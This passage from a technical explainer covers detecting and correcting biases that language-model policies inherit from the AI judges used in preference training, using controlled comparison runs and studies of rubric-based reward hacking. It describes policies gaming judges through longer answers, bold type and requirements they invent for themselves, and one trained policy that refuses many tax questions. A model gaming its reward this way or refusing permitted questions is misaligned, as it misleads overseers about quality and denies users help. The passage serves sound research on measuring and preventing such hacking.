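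| Unknown bias, more disagreement than that | Thousands of human labels | Train on the human labels alone, and use the judge's only if they add something |
| Unknown bias | No human labels | None of these; collect a sample first |

The thresholds for DDPO come from the calculation above and from experiments that used a fifth of the data as the human sample, so they are rough guides. Correcting the same bias twice can overshoot. If the labels already favor long answers as often as people do, adding the full length penalty makes the policy's answers shorter than people want.

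The choice between correcting labels and correcting the loss rests more on algebra than on experiments. Lu and colleagues compared losses on uncorrected labels, Zhao and colleagues compared corrected reward models under one loss, and Xia and colleagues compared their methods with uncorrected training. None of them trained copies of one policy on the same small judge's verdicts, some with corrected labels and others with a corrected loss, and then had people judge the length and quality of the answers.

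## Checking a trained policy for its judge's biases

A policy may write longer answers after preference training for reasons other than its judge's bias. People may prefer the longer answers too, DPO may have added length because it sums over tokens, or the training data may have caused the change regardless of the labels. Comparing the policy before and after training can't separate these causes, because they all act at once. A developer can do so by repeating the training with different verdicts and keeping everything else the same.

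### Four runs that differ only in the verdicts

The developer trains four copies of the policy from the same starting weights, on the same prompts and pairs of answers, with the same algorithm and settings. Only the labels differ:

- Judge's labels: the small judge's own verdicts.
- Gold labels: verdicts from people, reference answers or a much stronger model.
- Random labels: a coin toss picks each winner.
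- Gold labels with random errors: the gold labels, with as many flipped at random as the judge gets wrong.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Random labels against the starting policy | What training changes whatever the verdicts are |
| Gold labels against random labels | What good verdicts teach |
| Gold labels with random errors against gold labels | What the judge's error rate would cost if its errors were random |
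| Judge's labels against gold labels with random errors | What the pattern in the judge's errors adds |

The last comparison tests for an inherited bias. Both sets of labels contain the same number of errors, so any difference between the policies must come from which labels are wrong or from chance. The pattern of a judge's errors may also improve the policy. Tao and Li's judge trained a better policy than random flips did, so a policy trained on a judge's labels can have higher quality than one trained on random errors and still have inherited a bias.

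The run with random labels is useful because a change that also appears there isn't evidence about the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models improved substantially when trained on spurious rewards.

When the judge scores answers during training, each policy writes its own answers, so the developer can only keep the prompts, starting weights and settings fixed. The random-error grader should then match the judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection separately, and give a repeated answer the same verdict each time. The rates will match only at the start, since the judge's errors may grow as the policy learns to exploit them. (Yue and Vance's copied rejections are a finer version of this control.)

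It also helps to check that the comparison can detect a bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that plants known biases in a judge to study how they lead to reward hacking. A developer can do the same on a small scale by adding a bonus for a harmless phrase and checking whether the measurements reveal it.

### An invented example

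The measurements should cover length and formatting, accuracy and refusals for each kind of question, and scores from both the judge and a gold evaluation. Lyu and colleagues' exposure score can help decide which habits to count first. All the numbers below are invented. The judge gets 30% of its labels wrong, and each figure for a trained policy is the average of three runs.

| Measure | Starting policy | Random labels | Gold labels | Gold labels, random errors | Judge's labels |
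|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 180 | 185 | 225 | 210 | 310 |
| Answers with bold type | 10% | 11% | 14% | 12% | 48% |
| History questions answered correctly | 60% | 59% | 72% | 68% | 69% |
| Tax questions answered correctly | 55% | 54% | 66% | 63% | 49% |
| Tax questions refused | 4% | 5% | 4% | 5% | 24% |
| Judge's score, out of 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Wins against starting policy, gold evaluation | n/a | 50% | 66% | 62% | 54% |

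Suppose repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for a rate, or 10 words for a length. With three runs of each kind, differences of less than about 7 points or 23 words could be due to chance.

Training on the judge's labels added 130 words, and training on gold labels added 45, so some of the growth reflects a preference that the gold source shares. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute all 130 words to the judge. The judge's policy writes 100 words more than the random-error policy, and this difference can be attributed to the pattern in the judge's errors.

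None of the other runs changed the use of bold type much, so nearly all of the increase comes from the judge's pattern of errors.

On history questions, the judge's policy is 3 points less accurate than the gold-label policy and 1 point more accurate than the random-error policy. Both differences could be due to chance, so they are not evidence that the policy inherited an error from the judge.

On tax questions, accuracy fell below where it started and ended 14 points below the random-error policy's, mostly because the judge's policy refuses 24% of them. When it does answer, it is right 64% of the time (49 out of 76), close to the random-error policy's 66% (63 out of 95), so training with the judge mainly made it refuse more. On a test with equal numbers of history and tax questions, overall accuracy would rise from 57.5% to 59%, hiding the drop on tax questions.

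In the last two lines, the judge scores its own policy highest, but the gold evaluation ranks that policy below the other two that learned from gold labels.

### Plotting the two scores over training

A single comparison at the end of training can miss the point where the judge's score and real quality diverge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore graded the same answers with two judges every 20 steps. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini judging answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, provided the reference measure of quality. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%.

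Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't cause such a divergence, because it would only shift that judge's curve by a constant. That is true of a judge that is equally generous to every answer, but not of one with a taste for some feature, because the policy's use of the feature changes during training. With $b$ as the strength of the taste and $\bar\varphi$ as the average amount of the feature in the policy's answers,

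$$\text{change in score} = \text{change in quality} + b \times \text{change in } \bar\varphi$$

An evaluator that adds 0.4 to the reward per 100 words would give the invented policy 0.52 for its extra 130 words. Even if quality hadn't changed, the policy would win about 63% of comparisons with its starting point. An evaluator that penalizes long answers could show a decline in quality where there is none. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out from the curves that the gold judge's errors change with the policy. They also examined the answers and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

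To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as satisfied. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of these criteria that all three models on a reference panel rejected. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the runs in each domain differed only in the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Each setup was run only once, and gpt-oss-120b is far larger than the policy.

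They also propose a check that doesn't require a second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much their log-probability per token falls when the rubric is removed. In all four runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. However, the drop tracks success on the rubric, so it can't be used to find flaws in the rubric.

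### Evaluators that share the judge's taste

Such flaws can be large. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b as judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and the trained policy scored better than the original when evaluated with the same rubrics.

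An evaluator can also share the training judge's preferences because the two models are related. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Mistral-7B (a "student") on answers written by GPT-4o and another on answers written by Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had GPT-4o and Gemini each compare the two students. Their leakage score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The average score was 23.6%. If the students are equally good, this means each wins about 62% of the comparisons judged by the model that trained it and about 38% of those judged by the other.

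Leakage weakened as the evaluator became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data, from 8.9% for a close relative to 2.8% for an older relative. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed almost no leakage toward their own students.

These students imitated another model's text. In the test closest to judge training, GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between answers written by the policy, which then trained on those choices with DPO. The leakage score fell to 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 52.6% and 47.4%. That is small, but it comes from one pair of judges, and a developer may need to compare two training runs that differ by no more than that.

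Rewriting the answers in a neutral style before judging them cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for one pair, so style seems to account for much of the effect. But paraphrasing didn't help in a separate test on human-labeled comparisons. In that test, adjusting the evaluator's scores with a held-out set reduced the excess of errors in favor of related models from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

### Length-controlled win rates and later corrections

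The best-known correction for an evaluator's taste is the one behind AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the evaluator's verdicts. With the reference model fixed, it has the form

$$P(\text{policy wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\frac{\Delta T}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta T)} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

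Here $\theta$ is the policy's general strength, $\Delta T$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt. The constants $\phi$ and $\psi$ set how much length and difficulty matter for this policy. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

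Without the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. With the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with rankings from human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that improvement is weak (p = 0.07).

The method can miss an inherited length bias because it learns the effect of length from differences among a policy's own answers. If every answer is longer than the reference by a similar amount, the effect of length is almost impossible to separate from general strength, and the regression is designed to attribute the advantage to strength first. The method also doesn't correct for a judge's preference for bold type or flattery unless the developer adds a term for each. A controlled win rate doesn't show whether a policy has become wordy, so the developer still has to report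 length.

Matching each answer with a reference of similar length, as Hu and colleagues did in their AdapAlpaca benchmark, makes the regression unnecessary. The Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark offers style control, which adjusts for formatting as well as length. But one policy in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which made up requirements that its own answers met, scored level with o3 even with style control applied. These corrections adjust only for known features, so they can't remove the effect of a strategy that relies on something else.

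### One set of rubrics, several judges

A study from October 2026 comes close to the comparison described here, although its judges aren't small. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical prompts and changed only the judge. The judges of known size have roughly 30 times as many parameters as the policy, or more. Average answer lengths on 1,000 test prompts differed widely:

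| Training judge | Average characters | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97.0% |

The differences between the trained policies reflect the choice of judge, or chance. All of them grew by at least 1,400 characters, and without runs on gold and random labels nobody can tell whether that common growth came from the rubrics, the algorithm or a taste that all the judges share. (The figures are also rough, since the paper gives a different average for GPT-4o-mini elsewhere.)

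Whether the wordiness looked harmful depended on the test. When the evaluation cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 20.8%, below the untrained policy's 26.6%. On the full English test with a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 32.2%, above the untrained policy's 25.7%.

GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the main evaluator, so Liu, Harrington and colleagues had an unrelated model, GLM-5.3-Flash, grade the same saved answers again:

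| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |

The two policies trained with GPT judges lost the most points when GLM replaced GPT-4o-mini as evaluator, as they would if they had learned something that GPT-4o-mini scores highly and GLM doesn't. If GLM were only stricter, all the policies should have lost similar amounts. The policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek as judges were practically tied when GPT-4o-mini evaluated them, but the DeepSeek one led by more than 2 points when GLM did.

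GPT-4o-mini's leniency may be part of the explanation. In further runs that paired it with a newer DeepSeek judge, the two disagreed strongly on about a quarter of answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. One answer directly contradicted an essential criterion about a child's right to refuse to donate bone marrow. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

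The pattern has exceptions. A policy trained with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini lost only 0.90 points under GLM, while one trained with DeepSeek and Gemini, neither of which is a GPT model, lost 2.50. The paper doesn't report repeated medical runs for each judge, so the evidence for a link to model family is only suggestive.

### After finding a bias

Once the comparison suggests that the judge caused the habit, the developer has to find where the reward favors it. The direct way is to compare the rewards for answers to the same prompt with and without the habit, as OpenAI did with its creature words. If the rewards don't favor the habit, the cause may be earlier training data or the loss, as with DPO's sum over tokens.

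The next step is to correct the labels or the reward and train again. In the rubric study, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815. The score rose from 29.6% to 31.4%, though on the test that cut off long answers. Yang and colleagues' less targeted method leaves random criteria out of the reward at each step. It doesn't remove the source of the problem, but in their science runs with the 8-billion-parameter policy, it reduced the fall in the gold score from 21.5 points to 16.4 at best.

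Retraining should start from the policy as it was before training on the biased reward. In the formula for the ideal policy, a feature that earns no bonus keeps the share it had in the reference model. If 48% of the reference model's answers contain bold type, a corrected reward with no bonus for bold leaves the share at 48%.

The developer also has to search any data that the biased policy helped to produce, including supervised examples, preference pairs, training data for other judges and example verdicts in prompts. Counting how often the habit appears in material from before and after the biased reward shows where it has spread. Even small remnants may matter. When Li and colleagues mixed one model's answers into other training data at shares from 10% to 70%, leakage rose with the share and had no clear safe level. In another test, they trained a fresh copy of Mistral-7B on a student's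 answers, and the original judges still favored their own line of students, with leakage scores of 19% to 22%.
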